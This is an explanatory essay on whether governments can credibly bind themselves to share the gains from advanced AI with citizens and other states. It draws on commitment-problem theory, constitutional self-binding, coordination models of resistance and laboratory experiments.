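# Can states bind themselves to share the gains from AI? Lessons from constitutions, courts, parliaments, treaties and debt

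## The problem of promising a share before the gains exist

No higher authority can force a government to keep its promises. If a company breaks a contract, a court can seize its assets. But a government pays the judges and commands the police who would have to enforce its promises to its own citizens, and no police enforce its promises to other states. Political scientists call a promise a *credible commitment* when others have good reason to expect the promiser to keep it when the time comes. For centuries, states have tried to make their promises credible through constitutions, independent courts, parliaments that control taxation, and ratified treaties.

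Advanced artificial intelligence makes the old problem harder. The state that leads in AI (the *leading state*) may gain a great deal of income, technology and security (the *AI gains*). It may want to promise its citizens or other countries a share well before the gains arrive, because it needs cooperation now. By the time payment falls due, it may have grown so strong that nobody can make it pay. The *weaker party* is whoever holds the promise and could not force payment later, whether citizens, a region or a foreign state.

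### What a state could promise, and to whom

For promises between countries, the fullest catalogue comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, define benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. They sort the options by what changes hands:

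- **Resources** for building AI, such as computing power, data, trained people and knowledge of training methods.
- **Access** to finished systems, through applications, programming interfaces or open models that anyone can download.
- **Proceeds**, meaning a portion of company profits or tax revenue, which could reach recipients as cash, through a global fund or as shares in AI companies.

Security is another benefit that states could share. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis's summary of the report, mentions sharing defensive tools that strengthen cybersecurity or detect new pandemics. A leading state could also promise simply to leave others alone.

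These forms differ in how easily the giver can take them back. A country keeps the chips it has received and the engineers it has trained. A downloaded model keeps working after relations worsen, though it falls behind as newer ones appear. The provider of a remote service can switch off access, and the giver can end a yearly payment by leaving it out of the budget. Shares formally last longer, but their value depends on the company law of the state that granted them.

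Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind calls for leading states to share the gains from AI: economic growth in poorer countries, those countries' wish to develop and steer the technology for themselves, and the leading states' foreign-policy interests. Sharing could serve those interests by winning markets from a rival, rewarding countries that accept safety standards, and making second place in an AI race less frightening. The foreign-policy motive is probably the most likely to move a leading state, but much of it depends on there being a rival, so it weakens if the leader wins.

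The same researchers list five difficulties. Sharing may be redundant if markets spread AI anyway (Clare and colleagues point to falling prices and to open models with hundreds of millions of downloads across more than 150 countries). Companies and states may refuse to give up anything valuable. Wider access may put dangerous capabilities in more hands. Strategic aims may limit sharing, as export controls on advanced chips already do. And a supplier could coerce a recipient that comes to depend on it. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, also point to the discouraging record of earlier agreements on genetic resources, under which poorer countries usually don't receive the benefits of research on their material, such as pandemic-related products.

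Promises to citizens and to foreigners can take similar forms, such as cash, ownership or cheap access to AI services, but they differ in who could punish a breach. Citizens can vote, sue, strike or withhold taxes. A foreign government can retaliate in trade, join a rival or, in the extreme, fight. A state could stop fearing one group while still fearing the other, so a device that protects citizens may do nothing for foreigners.

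### What governments have pledged so far

By late 2026 governments had produced more statements of intent than obligations. On 17 July 2026 President Xi Jinping announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai. It had 29 founding countries (Lim and Lim, 2026, *Chinese President Xi Jinping urges equitable development at Shanghai AI forum*). Xi said that countries must help the Global South with "capacity building" and prevent a "new historical injustice in AI", according to China's state news agency (Xinhua, 2026, *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body*). A call for capacity building commits the speaker to a direction of policy, but it gives no country a sum to claim or a date on which to claim it.

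The prospective recipients asked for a role in AI at least as much as for money. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, said in Shanghai that emerging economies must contribute to AI and not just consume what others develop, and Cambodia's Hun Manet spoke of respect for national sovereignty (Xinhua, *World leaders champion AI development for good purposes, shared benefits*, 2026). In September, developing countries pressed for more influence over the rules for AI (Reuters, in Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026).

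In the United States, discussion has focused on sharing the gains with citizens. *Who Gets the AI Money?* (Hembree, 2026) reports that President Trump says the American public should get a cut of the AI boom. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for a public wealth fund that would hold half of the largest AI companies. *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) describes the fund as worth about $1,000 a year to each person at first. In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne has proposed a National AI Dividend Fund in his essay *A Piece of the Machine* (2026). None of these proposals is binding. In October, *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) still described the AI wealth fund as an idea in circulation.

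### Drexler's argument from abundance

One line of thought suggests that none of this need be very contentious. The engineer Eric Drexler argues that AI could enlarge the total so much that fighting over it would make no sense. Drexler (2018), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, gives the name "Paretotopia" to the range of outcomes in which all parties see very large gains. (A Pareto improvement, in economics, leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off.)

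Suppose two parties each hold half of a total of 1. If the total grows by 50 per cent and one party takes nine tenths of the new total, the other drops from 0.5 to 0.15, so the parties have good reason to fight over the split. If the total instead grows a thousandfold, a party left with a tenth holds 100, which is 200 times what it started with.

A party gains little by taking more than an equal share. Drexler measures benefit by the logarithm of resources, so each doubling adds the same benefit however rich a party already is. If total resources grow a thousandfold, an equal split raises a party's benefit by about 6.9, and taking nine tenths raises it by about 7.5. The extra 0.6 comes with a risk of conflict that could destroy everything, and Drexler concludes that this risk outweighs the gain from trying to take everything.

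But 0.6 is still more than zero, so the grab is a bad bet only because it risks conflict, and that risk exists only while the other side can do some damage. If one party becomes strong enough to take nine tenths safely, logarithmic utility no longer gives it a reason to hold back. The abundance therefore gives those behind a reason to stand aside only if they believe they will get a reasonable share *after* they have lost the power to insist on it.

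Drexler acknowledges part of this. In the essay version of *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he concedes that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic". He also asserts, without arguing the point there, that unequal parties can still be secure from one another. He says his case needs decision-makers to face what is in effect a single choice, seen from today's position, and that a series of smaller choices is different. A leading state that has promised a share will face the series, because it has to decide again in every budget whether to keep paying.

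### The commitment problem

An invented example shows how a deal that both sides want can still fail. Suppose the gains from AI will total 100, and the leading state promises 20 to a weaker state in return for cooperation. The weaker state could instead obstruct, say by cutting off materials the leader needs or by siding with the leader's rival. Obstruction would destroy 25 and leave 75, of which the leader would get 60 and the weaker state 15. If the weaker state cooperates, the leader pulls ahead and from then on would lose only 2 by breaking its promise.

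| What happens | Leading state | Weaker state |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, and the leader pays | 80 | 20 |
| Obstruction now | 60 | 15 |
| Cooperation, and the leader keeps everything | 98 | 0 |

Once ahead, the leader gets 80 if it shares and 98 if it keeps the promised 20, so it keeps the 20. The weaker state can foresee this and expects 15 if it obstructs and nothing if it cooperates. It therefore obstructs, and both sides end up worse off than under the proposed deal.

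Haggling over the share does not help, because a leader that loses only 2 by a breach will pay at most 2, whatever figure it signed. Both sides would prefer any payment between 15 and 40 to obstruction, but for any such deal to work, the leader must stand to lose at least 15 from a breach *at the time of payment*. For the promised 20, it must stand to lose at least 20.

This is the *commitment problem*: a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side will later gain by breaking it, and both know this. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) uses it to help explain why states sometimes fight, even though war is destructive and some peaceful settlement should always leave both sides better off. He considers a state whose chance of winning a war is about to rise. Once it is stronger, it will demand as much as its neighbour would concede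 rather than fight, and it cannot bind itself to ask for less. The neighbour foresees those demands and may do better by attacking at once. Sincerity would not solve the problem, because both states in the model already know each other's motives perfectly, and those motives never change.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and transitions to democracy, so it also applies to promises made to citizens. It arises under four conditions: the parties are dividing a stream of benefits but cannot bind themselves to future divisions; each can use some form of power to lock in a share; using that power wastes part of the total; and the balance of power is shifting. Bargaining then breaks down if the shift in a single period is larger than the surplus the parties save by not fighting.

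In the simplest version, let *d* be the fraction of the total that a war destroys and Δ the rise in the stronger side's chance of winning. If the states care enough about the future, the declining side fights when Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. If a war would destroy a quarter of the total, the declining side fights when the stronger side's chance of winning will rise by more than about 33 percentage points, for instance from 50% to 85%. Large, fast shifts in power therefore rule out bargains that slower shifts would allow.

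Powell's model allows the rising side to pay early. The most it can credibly offer is everything available today, plus whatever part of the future it could not secure for itself by force. This helps little with AI because the gains do not exist yet. The leading state would have to compensate other states for a share of very large future gains out of the much smaller resources available today.

All this assumes that the weaker party has something to withhold. A poor country that cannot slow the leader down has nothing to bargain with, so the leader has no selfish reason to make its promises to that country believable. Wiaterek and Snoeij therefore look for bargaining power, and suggest India, whose huge market the technology companies want.

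### Two ways a sincere promise can fail

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this theory directly to AI. It considers a promise by the United States not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other countries, and identifies two obstacles, both of which also apply to promises to share the gains from AI.

The *power shift problem* is that penalties which deter a breach today become trivial once the promiser is far stronger. In the invented example, the leader's loss from a breach might be 30 at the signing and 2 by the time it has to pay. Growth alone can cause some of this drop, because a forfeit that looks ruinous now may seem minor if AI makes the economy many times larger.

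The *type shift problem* is that those who sincerely made the promise may change their aims or be replaced. In game theory, a player's "type" is what it wants, which others cannot observe. In the standard models a player's type is fixed, but governments change hands, and Patell and Guest add that adversaries may expect American aims to become more aggressive as the United States nears dominance. They examine remedies such as costly signals and assets held in escrow, and conclude that credible commitment is difficult in the hardest case, where everyone is certain that one state will gain overwhelming capabilities.

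A promise to share is in one respect harder to keep than a promise of restraint, because the state has to hand something over year after year instead of doing nothing.

### Would AI give any state overwhelming power?

How bad the power shift gets depends on how large an advantage AI gives one state, which is still an open question. Strategists use the term *decisive strategic advantage* for one state's ability to get its way in every field of power and to stay in that position indefinitely. A government has *overwhelming AI power*, a similar idea, when AI makes it so strong that no domestic group or foreign state can impose a serious penalty on it.

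Patell and Guest cite Leopold Aschenbrenner, and Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, among others, for the view that AI could bring such an advantage. A small lead might compound, as better systems help to build still better ones. The leader could then design new weapons, carry out devastating cyberattacks and perhaps upset nuclear deterrence. Sceptics answer that a nuclear-armed rival can retaliate if even a few of its weapons survive. To push the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, the leader would need many demanding technical conditions to hold at once. Patell and Guest say it is "not at all clear" that the advantage is possible.

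Events in 2026 have not settled the matter. Xinhua reported that Chinese open models had passed 10 billion downloads by July, which suggests that capability spreads. But delegates at a Shanghai conference warned that advanced computing could become concentrated in rich economies (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). The main question is whether AI could disable a nuclear arsenal before its owner used it. Neither fact helps answer that, and no state has publicly shown that AI can do it.

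A government that fears a rival will become dominant has a motive to act before it knows whether that will happen. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* uses Fearon's argument to claim that there is a significant risk of war in the period before one state builds superintelligence. Specialists disagree widely about how likely such a war is. Patell and Guest point out that uncertainty also helps the state making the promise, because a rival needs less reassurance if it doubts the advantage will ever come or expects it to be temporary.

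Nuclear deterrence, the sceptics' best argument, does less to protect promises of a share than it seems to. Nuclear weapons can deter an attack on a country's survival, but hardly anyone would believe a threat to use them over an unpaid share. Most of the countries hoping for a share have no nuclear weapons, and such weapons don't help the leading state's own citizens. The leader also doesn't need total dominance to break its promise. In the invented example, the promise of 20 fails as soon as the leader would lose less than 20 by breaking it, and a state could reach that point while its rivals were still able to defend themselves.

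## What it means for a state to bind itself

The invented deal fails because the leading state will lose too little by breaking its promise, so it would have to arrange in advance to lose more. Political theorists use the term *self-binding*, or precommitment, for an act by which a state makes a promise harder or more damaging for itself to break later. They have long disagreed about whether a state can bind itself.

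### Hobbes's objection

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought a state could not bind itself. In *Of Civil Laws* (Standard Ebooks edition), a chapter of his 1651 book *Leviathan*, he argues that the sovereign, whether one person or an assembly, makes the laws and can repeal them. Because the sovereign can escape a law whenever it likes, Hobbes reasons, it was never subject to that law, and so "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound".

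Hobbes also denies that age protects a law, since an old custom remains law only while the sovereign stays silent about it. He gives the sovereign the right to appoint the law's interpreters. A government that had promised its citizens "a fair share" of the AI gains could therefore keep the law and have its own appointees decide what was fair.

In Homer's story, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. Spinoza, whom the political theorist Jon Elster (2000) quotes in *Ulysses Unbound*, thought that kings could bind themselves in the same way by instructing their ministers and judges to refuse any command that broke the fundamental laws. This works only if the ministers actually refuse, and if the king can neither replace them nor manage without them.

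Elster came to doubt the comparison. He had made Ulysses the model of self-binding in a 1979 book, but in the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to the later book he reports that a remark by the historian Jens Arup Seip changed his view of constitutions: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitutions are mainly acts of self-restraint. He points out that Ulysses also constrained his rowers, by putting wax in their ears.

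In *Institutional commitments and democracy*, Ignacio Sánchez-Cuenca (1997) gives two examples that distinguish binding oneself from binding others. A religious government that writes Sunday closing into the constitution binds shopkeepers and later governments but gives up nothing it wants. A government that forbids itself to subsidise state-owned firms restricts its own choices.

A promise to share the AI gains could be a way for a government to bind itself or to bind its successors. Ministers who sincerely want to share lose little by entrenching the rule, because it is meant to constrain successors who may not want to. Entrenchment is a sensible response to the type shift problem. But unlike Ulysses, those successors never asked to be bound, so they have no reason to be grateful afterwards.

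Sánchez-Cuenca writes that people can bind themselves by removing an option or by making it less attractive. Hernán Cortés removed the option of retreat by sinking his ships, but laws can't remove options in this way. Article 79 of Germany's Basic Law forbids any change to certain fundamental articles, but on Sánchez-Cuenca's reading a later parliament could amend Article 79 itself, and the whole constitution lapses if enough people stop accepting it.

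He also finds that whatever makes a commitment hard to escape makes it hard to adopt. Commitments that pass easily tend to be weak. In 1985 the US Congress passed a law meant to balance the federal budget by 1991. The law exempted crucial programmes from the automatic cuts, and Congress changed the schedule of cuts in 1987. The deficit in 1991 was $265 billion.

### Wanting to keep a promise, and having no choice

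The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle gave names to two different reasons to trust a promise, which the economic historian Douglass North explains in *Institutions and Credible Commitment*. A promise has *motivational* credibility if the promiser will still want to keep it when the time comes, and *imperative* credibility if the promiser will be unable to do anything else, like Ulysses tied to the mast.

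North applies both ideas to an absolute ruler who wants to be as rich as possible. The ruler could seize everything his subjects own, but only once. He earns more over the years by letting them keep part of what they produce, provided they trust him not to confiscate it later. He might ensure that keeping his word remains profitable for him, which is motivational credibility. Or he might hand rights and coercive power to his subjects or their representatives, which North counts as imperative credibility. A war or the ruler's approaching death makes confiscation more attractive, because later income matters less to him.

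Sánchez-Cuenca objects that a motivational commitment isn't really a commitment, since someone who will want to keep a promise has no need to bind himself. That seems right about a government that would have paid anyway, but not about a ruler who deliberately changes his own incentives. Such a ruler has attached a penalty to breaking the promise, which is one of Sánchez-Cuenca's own two methods.

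The imperative kind of binding is rarer among states than it looks, because what feels like compulsion to a ruler depends on other people's motives and strength. A ruler who gives coercive power to a parliament, for example, stays bound only while its members want to use that power and he cannot take it back.

### Why would the institution last?

The legal scholar Daryl Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, turned this difficulty into a general argument about constitutions. It runs as follows:

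1. A government that has made a promise will sometimes prefer to break it.
2. The usual remedy is to give the decision to an institution, such as a court or an elected parliament, whose members will want the promise kept.
3. Anyone strong enough to break the promise may also be strong enough to abolish or ignore the institution.
4. The institution therefore makes the promise credible only if something further explains why the institution itself lasts.

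Levinson's best example is the vote. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain the spread of voting rights in nineteenth-century Britain as a commitment by the elite to redistribute wealth. In their account, the poor could threaten revolution only for short periods, and the elite would withdraw its concessions once the threat passed. The vote gave the poor lasting power. But Levinson asks why the elite could not withdraw the vote as well, since people too weak to defend a stream of payments may also have been too weak to defend democracy. A leading state that gave its citizens votes over an AI fund, instead of just promising them cash, would face the same question.

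His answer is a set of mechanisms that produce *entrenchment*, meaning whatever makes a rule hard to change, in law or in political fact. Each of them depends on something about the government:

| Mechanism | Why the arrangement lasts | What has to be true of the government |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Fighting over new rules would cost more than living with the old ones | It would suffer in the fight too |
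| Repeated dealings | Those in power treat rivals well because the rivals may govern next, or because they need a good reputation | It may lose office, or need others' cooperation later |
| Investment | Parties, lawyers and lobbyists have spent years learning to work the system | These groups can obstruct it |
| Political feedback | The arrangement gives money or power to people who then defend it | It still needs their support |
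| Habit | People stop seeing change as a real option | The people who run it share the habit |

Political feedback is probably the mechanism most relevant to a promised dividend. Levinson cites Social Security, the American state pension, which created a large group of recipients who resist cuts. The same effect protects voting rights in a democracy, since people rarely vote to disenfranchise themselves.

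These mechanisms answer Hobbes's argument for an ordinary state. His sovereign has a single will and can act on it freely, whereas real governments consist of many people and rely on many more. A legal power to repeal a law is of little use if using it would start a civil war. But this answer depends on no one holding the power Hobbes had in mind. A government with overwhelming AI power would come close to holding it, and habit would be the only one of these mechanisms left to restrain it.

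Muthoo and Shepsle (2017) argue in a working paper, *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change*, that a set of rules lasts as long as no decisive coalition is both willing and able to replace it. Whether such a coalition exists, they say, depends on things like who has the guns, votes or money. In 1890 Thomas Reed, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, began counting members as present even if they refused to answer to their names. The rules did not allow this, but the majority backed him and changed the rules to match a few weeks later. The Roman general Sulla broke a long-standing ban by marching an army into Rome, then rewrote the constitution.

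Levinson does see a reason why institutions might outlast particular policies. A procedure generates many decisions, and nobody can foresee exactly who will gain or lose from them all. With a fixed payment, everyone knows who loses, and the loser has a clear reason to attack it. This is a reason to give the weaker party a say in decisions rather than promise it a sum. The advantage shrinks, though, if a government expects to stay dominant, because it can then predict which procedures will constrain it.

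In a review of Levinson's article for the online law journal Jotwell, Louis Michael Seidman accepted Levinson's mechanisms but drew a more radical conclusion. He argued that they hold back tyranny whether or not a country has a constitution, so the duty to obey one is unnecessary. He granted that a written text can sometimes give people a common point to rally around, an idea that the political scientist Barry Weingast developed into a game-theoretic model. If Seidman is right, writing an AI dividend into a constitution would add little by itself, and the dividend's main protection would be the millions of voters already receiving it.

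### Intentions, completed transfers and other people's threats

A cabinet can sincerely intend to keep a promise without binding itself, because sincerity does not make the promise harder to break or the consequences of breaking it worse.

A completed transfer is also different, because once the weaker party has its share, the state has nothing left to pay and only has to keep a smaller promise not to take the share back. No state can transfer gains that do not exist yet. Handing over stock in AI companies leaves most of the original promise outstanding, since later governments can still reduce the stock's value.

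Sometimes a state keeps its word only because the other side can still hurt it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022, preliminary draft) models this in a race between two states, a leader and a laggard. In each period, each state decides whether to pay for research, which may bring a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both. At some unknown point, a discovery yields "transformative AI", which brings the winner a lasting benefit and the loser lasting harm. The leader can also share some of its knowledge with the laggard.

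Suppose the leader pays the laggard to stay out of the race. The gap between them then grows until the leader could stop paying without fearing that the laggard would start racing again. The laggard foresees this and plans to resume racing just before that point. The leader foresees that too and plans to stop paying even sooner. The same reasoning repeats back to the first payment, so they never make the deal. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

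Sharing technology can avoid the problem. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, and in return the laggard does no research. The gap stays constant, so the laggard's threat to resume racing doesn't weaken over time. The laggard saves the cost of research, and both states avoid the accidents its research would have caused.

Sharing technology prevents a race only if the gap suits both sides. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical cases, a laggard that is one discovery behind prefers to race, and a leader that is three or more ahead prefers to stop sharing, so both keep to the deal only when the gap is exactly two. When they make losing the race less harmful, no gap works, because the leader no longer minds a race enough to share technology to avoid one. In some cases, payments work where sharing technology does not. If discoveries come slowly, the leader may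 have to go on paying for so long that the laggard is content not to race.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to seek them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Several of those states could have built a bomb within about a decade, which gave them bargaining power. Sharing technology can also be dangerous, since some of the studies Stafford and Trager cite suggest that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons.

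The model ends when a state reaches transformative AI, and neither side can act after that. For a promise to share the gains from AI, this endpoint is the model's most important feature. The leader does not share its final discovery, and the laggard is worse off in every later period for having lost. The laggard's threat got it technology during the race but no share of the final gains. The leader could bind itself further by deliberately keeping the laggard close, but it would have to keep choosing to do so.

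### A test for every device

Three questions help in judging any device that a state might use to make its promise believable:

1. Who makes a breach costly?
2. What does that party's power rest on?
3. Would overwhelming AI power remove it?

A state may be bound by people inside it, such as judges, soldiers, taxpayers and voters. They have *internal leverage*, meaning they can hurt a government by withholding work, taxes, votes or obedience. This leverage lasts only while the government needs these things, so it disappears if AI can supply the work and income and deal with people who disobey. For instance, Spinoza's judges restrain a king only while someone carries out their rulings against his wishes.

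Other states and foreign creditors have *external leverage* over a government through trade, loans, alliances or arms. A government that no longer needs its own workers may still need another country's minerals or fear its missiles.

Some arrangements need no enforcer because nobody can undo them. For instance, a government cannot make foreign engineers forget what they have learned. The third question still applies, since a much stronger state may find ways to undo arrangements that once looked permanent, for example by destroying the data centres it helped to build.

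Those in power may also keep a promise because they think they should, even if nobody would penalize them for breaking it. The legal scholar Josh Chafetz stressed this kind of conviction in a reply to Levinson. Conviction does not depend on anyone else's strength, so the power shift problem need not affect it. It is still subject to the type shift problem, because the next government may not share it.

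## Constitutions as agreements on when to resist

If a government stopped paying a dividend that its constitution guaranteed, the text alone could not make it resume, but citizens perhaps could if enough of them acted at once. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law*, treats the protection of rights as a problem of coordination among citizens. He argues that a limit on government lasts if it is *self-enforcing*, meaning that officials do better by respecting it even though no outside power makes them.

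### Why the unharmed group stays out

Weingast's model has a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler can rob one group or both, and each group then decides whether to resist. A group gives something up by resisting, and resistance succeeds only if both groups take part.

In this example with invented numbers, each group holds 8, loses 3 if the ruler transgresses against it, and loses 1 if it resists, whether or not the resistance works. Suppose the ruler transgresses against group A.

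| | B resists | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A resists** | A has 7, B has 7 | A has 4, B has 8 |
| **A submits** | A has 5, B has 7 | A has 5, B has 8 |

Whatever A does, B ends up with 8 if it stays out and 7 if it resists, so it stays out. A can foresee this. Resisting alone would leave A with 4 instead of 5, so A submits and the ruler keeps the 3.

Robbing both groups is riskier for the ruler. Each group would have 5 if both submitted and 7 if both resisted, so each wants to resist as long as the other does. An AI dividend paid equally to every citizen should therefore be easier to defend than separate payments to particular regions or professions, because cancelling it would harm everyone at once. A government could still begin by excluding a small, unpopular group.

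Weingast applies the model to seventeenth-century England. The Tories largely stood by while the Stuart kings attacked the rights of the Whigs, the Tories' rivals. James II then turned on the Tories too, and the two parties joined to remove him in 1688. The Declaration of Rights that followed listed royal acts that both parties would treat as violations.

### What repetition and a written rule add

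B may help A if it expects to be the victim one day. Suppose the groups agree to defend each other, but if either one ever stays out, the agreement ends for good and the ruler robs both in every later round. If B helps A now, it has 7 in this round and 8 in each later one, because the ruler sees that robbery fails and stops trying. If B stays out, it has 8 now and 5 in each later round.

If B helps, it therefore loses 1 today but avoids losing 3 in every future round. Let δ be the weight B gives to the next round compared with this one. The avoided losses are worth 3δ/(1 − δ), which is more than 1 whenever δ is above one quarter, so even a fairly impatient group would help.

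The ruler can respond by sharing what he steals. If he passes 1 of the stolen 3 to B, staying out gives B 9 and helping leaves it with 2 less, so B helps only if δ exceeds two fifths. A government made rich by AI could afford much larger bribes. Bandeira (2024) raises the same difficulty for constitutions generally, since a powerful leader can bribe or threaten the people who are supposed to enforce them.

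Repetition makes mutual defence possible but not certain. The economists Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, note that the repeated game also has a stable outcome in which the ruler robs the same group for ever while the other group looks on. The outcome in a given country depends on what each group expects the other to do.

A constitution can help create those expectations. B has to recognize A's loss as a violation and not an ordinary policy dispute, and A has to know that B sees it that way. The two groups will often disagree about what counts as a violation, because they want different things from government, but a written rule gives them a shared definition. A clause promising citizens "a fair share" of the AI gains would define a violation poorly, since the government's supporters could always call the latest payment fair.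 If the clause instead required equal payments to every adult on 1 March, totalling a fifth of the tax on AI companies, everyone could notice a breach on the same day.

### When resistance may fail

In the model so far, joint resistance always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability *r*. If A resists and is certain of B's help, its expected payoff is 8*r* + 5(1 − *r*) − 1, or 4 + 3*r*. Submitting gives it 5. In a single confrontation, then, even A, the victim, resists only if *r* is greater than one third.

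If resisting cost 2 instead of 1, the threshold would be two thirds. At a cost of 3 or more, A would never resist for the money alone. Groups that care about the future might accept somewhat worse odds to deter the next robbery, but as *r* approaches zero, resisting no longer deters anyone. Marletta, in *An Economic Analysis of Constitutional Breakdown*, gets the same result from a more general model, in which constitutional order breaks down once the chance that the enforcers can punish a violation falls towards zero.

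In an ordinary state, a good constitution can also raise *r*, because more people turn out when they expect others to join them, and large crowds are hard to suppress. Against overwhelming AI power, numbers would no longer matter much, so both groups could submit even if they agreed perfectly on what the government had done wrong.

### Other reasons a government might obey

The political theorist Russell Hardin also saw constitutions as a form of coordination, but he relied less on the threat of revolt. In his 1989 essay *Why a Constitution?* he argued that a constitution works more like a convention than a contract. A contract needs an enforcer because each party may gain by cheating, but drivers keep to one side of the road without much policing because anyone who switched alone would crash.

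Hardin's view matches the coordination mechanism on Levinson's list, and it explains well why governments keep using the same procedures for elections or passing laws. Coordination seems a weaker guarantee for a dividend, because a government that withholds the money gains what the recipients lose and can leave the rest of the constitution in place.

Coordination can still matter when interests conflict. *Constitutional Secession Clauses* (Chen and Ordeshook, 1994) models a federation of three members, one of which is disadvantaged and might leave. Under certain conditions, two outcomes are stable. Either the member leaves and the others let it go, or it stays because they would punish it for leaving. A secession clause can move the federation to the outcome where the member leaves peacefully, without making anyone stronger. A region promised AI revenue might want such a clause as a remedy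 for non-payment, though it would be leaving the state that controls the AI.

Another view is that governments obey because a successor will judge their acts. Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech (2018), in *Consolidated Democracy, Constitutional Stability, and the Rule of Law*, build it on the choices of officials:

1. A government announces an unlawful policy and needs civil servants or police to carry it out.
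2. Officials who refuse may face punishment later, but only if the government is still acting unlawfully by then. A lawful government may not punish people for refusing unlawful orders.
3. If officials expect a return to legality, they have less to fear from refusing, so more of them refuse.
4. The refusals make the policy less rewarding, and the government abandons it, as the officials expected.

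Expecting the law to be followed thus makes it more likely to be followed. Naqvi and colleagues use this to explain why constitutional limits hold better in established democracies than in new ones. Their example is the American rule that soldiers must obey only lawful orders. When a candidate's remarks during the 2016 presidential campaign raised the prospect of unlawful orders, a former senior officer said the military would not carry them out.

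Officials also have to guess what their colleagues will do, since refusing alone is dangerous. Dragu and Polborn argue that widely known human rights laws help them guess, because each official knows that the others know the limits too. This is Weingast's mechanism applied to officials within the government.

The model assumes that everyone can recognise a violation and that the government cannot change the rule by legal means. It also fits some violations better than others. Rounding up opponents takes thousands of willing officials, but a government can stop a dividend by not sending the money. Drafters could reduce this weakness by making payment automatic, so that someone would have to carry out an unlawful order to stop it.

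The citizens in Weingast's model need a decent chance of winning, whereas these officials mainly need to believe that the lawbreaking is temporary. They would stop believing this if the government looked certain to stay in power permanently, even if it still depended on its staff. Rulers have usually depended on someone. Myerson (2008) argues in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* that even an autocrat needs a court where his supporters can judge how he treats them. AI that replaced soldiers and clerks could end that need.

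### Resistance games in the laboratory

*Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (Cason and Mui, 2007) reports an experiment in which paid participants played the game without facing the same partners repeatedly. Leaders robbed nobody in 7 per cent of cases when the two responders could not communicate, and in 25 to 37 per cent when the responders could exchange non-binding messages about whether they meant to resist. Leaders who could read the messages used them to choose their victims.

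For the 2012 study, Cason and Mui recruited 378 students at two universities and put them in groups of three, each with one leader and two responders. Each robbery cost the victim 6 but gave the leader only 3, because half was lost. A leader who robbed only one responder passed 1 to the other. If both responders resisted, the robbery always failed. The instructions used neutral labels and did not tell participants that the game was about tyranny.

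Playing repeatedly with the same partners helped less than Weingast's theory might suggest. In the later rounds, leaders robbed someone 92.5 per cent of the time when partners changed every round, and 67.4 per cent of the time when the same three people played together for fifty rounds. In games that could end after any round on the roll of a die, the rate was 87.9 per cent, not significantly different from the rate with changing partners.

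Leaders could also learn from earlier rounds who had resisted. Some eight-round games settled into regular robbery, and in nine of these, only the responder whom the leader had spared resisted in the first round. In eight of those nine, the leader targeted that responder next. When Cason and Mui shuffled the labels so that leaders could not tell who had resisted, spared responders resisted 30.2 per cent of the time, compared with 12.8 per cent when leaders could tell.

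Private messages made a bigger difference. Among groups that stayed together for fifty rounds and could communicate, the robbery rate fell below 45 per cent. The spared responder's message mattered most. The two responders jointly defeated the leader in 48 to 70 per cent of cases when both signalled resistance, but in at most 4 per cent when the spared responder did not.

The experiment also supports the case for equal payments. Responders defeated 69 per cent of early attempts to rob both of them. Leaders soon learned to target one responder instead, and after the tenth round 95.5 per cent of robberies had a single victim.

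Students playing for a few dozen dollars are in a very different position from citizens facing armed police, although in a 2015 experiment Cason and Mui found the same rates of robbery and resistance when small groups replaced individuals in each role. The experiments also favored resisters, because joint resistance never failed. Even so, leaders robbed someone in most rounds unless responders could both talk privately and stay together. Cason and Mui suggest that rulers have good reason to monitor their subjects' conversations, and give the example of China requiring microblog users to register under their real names. AI is likely to make such monitoring much cheaper.

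### Do voters punish violations they can recognise?

Voting against a leader is the easiest form of resistance, but even that requires a sacrifice if the alternative is a party the voter dislikes. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) tested how willing Americans were to make that sacrifice. In August and September 2018 they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,691 people, who made 21,604 choices between pairs of imaginary candidates for a state legislature. The candidates varied at random in party, policies and personal background. In some pairs, one candidate also held an undemocratic position, for example that a governor should ignore unfavourable rulings by judges appointed by the other party.

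Taking such a position cut a candidate's vote by 11.7 percentage points, from 50.0 to 38.3 per cent. In match-ups that resembled real elections, with candidates' policies matching their parties', the loss was only 3.5 points. About 13 per cent of respondents would abandon their own party's candidate over a violation if that meant voting for the other party. Voters punished candidates more severely for underpaying taxes or having extramarital affairs than for taking such a position.

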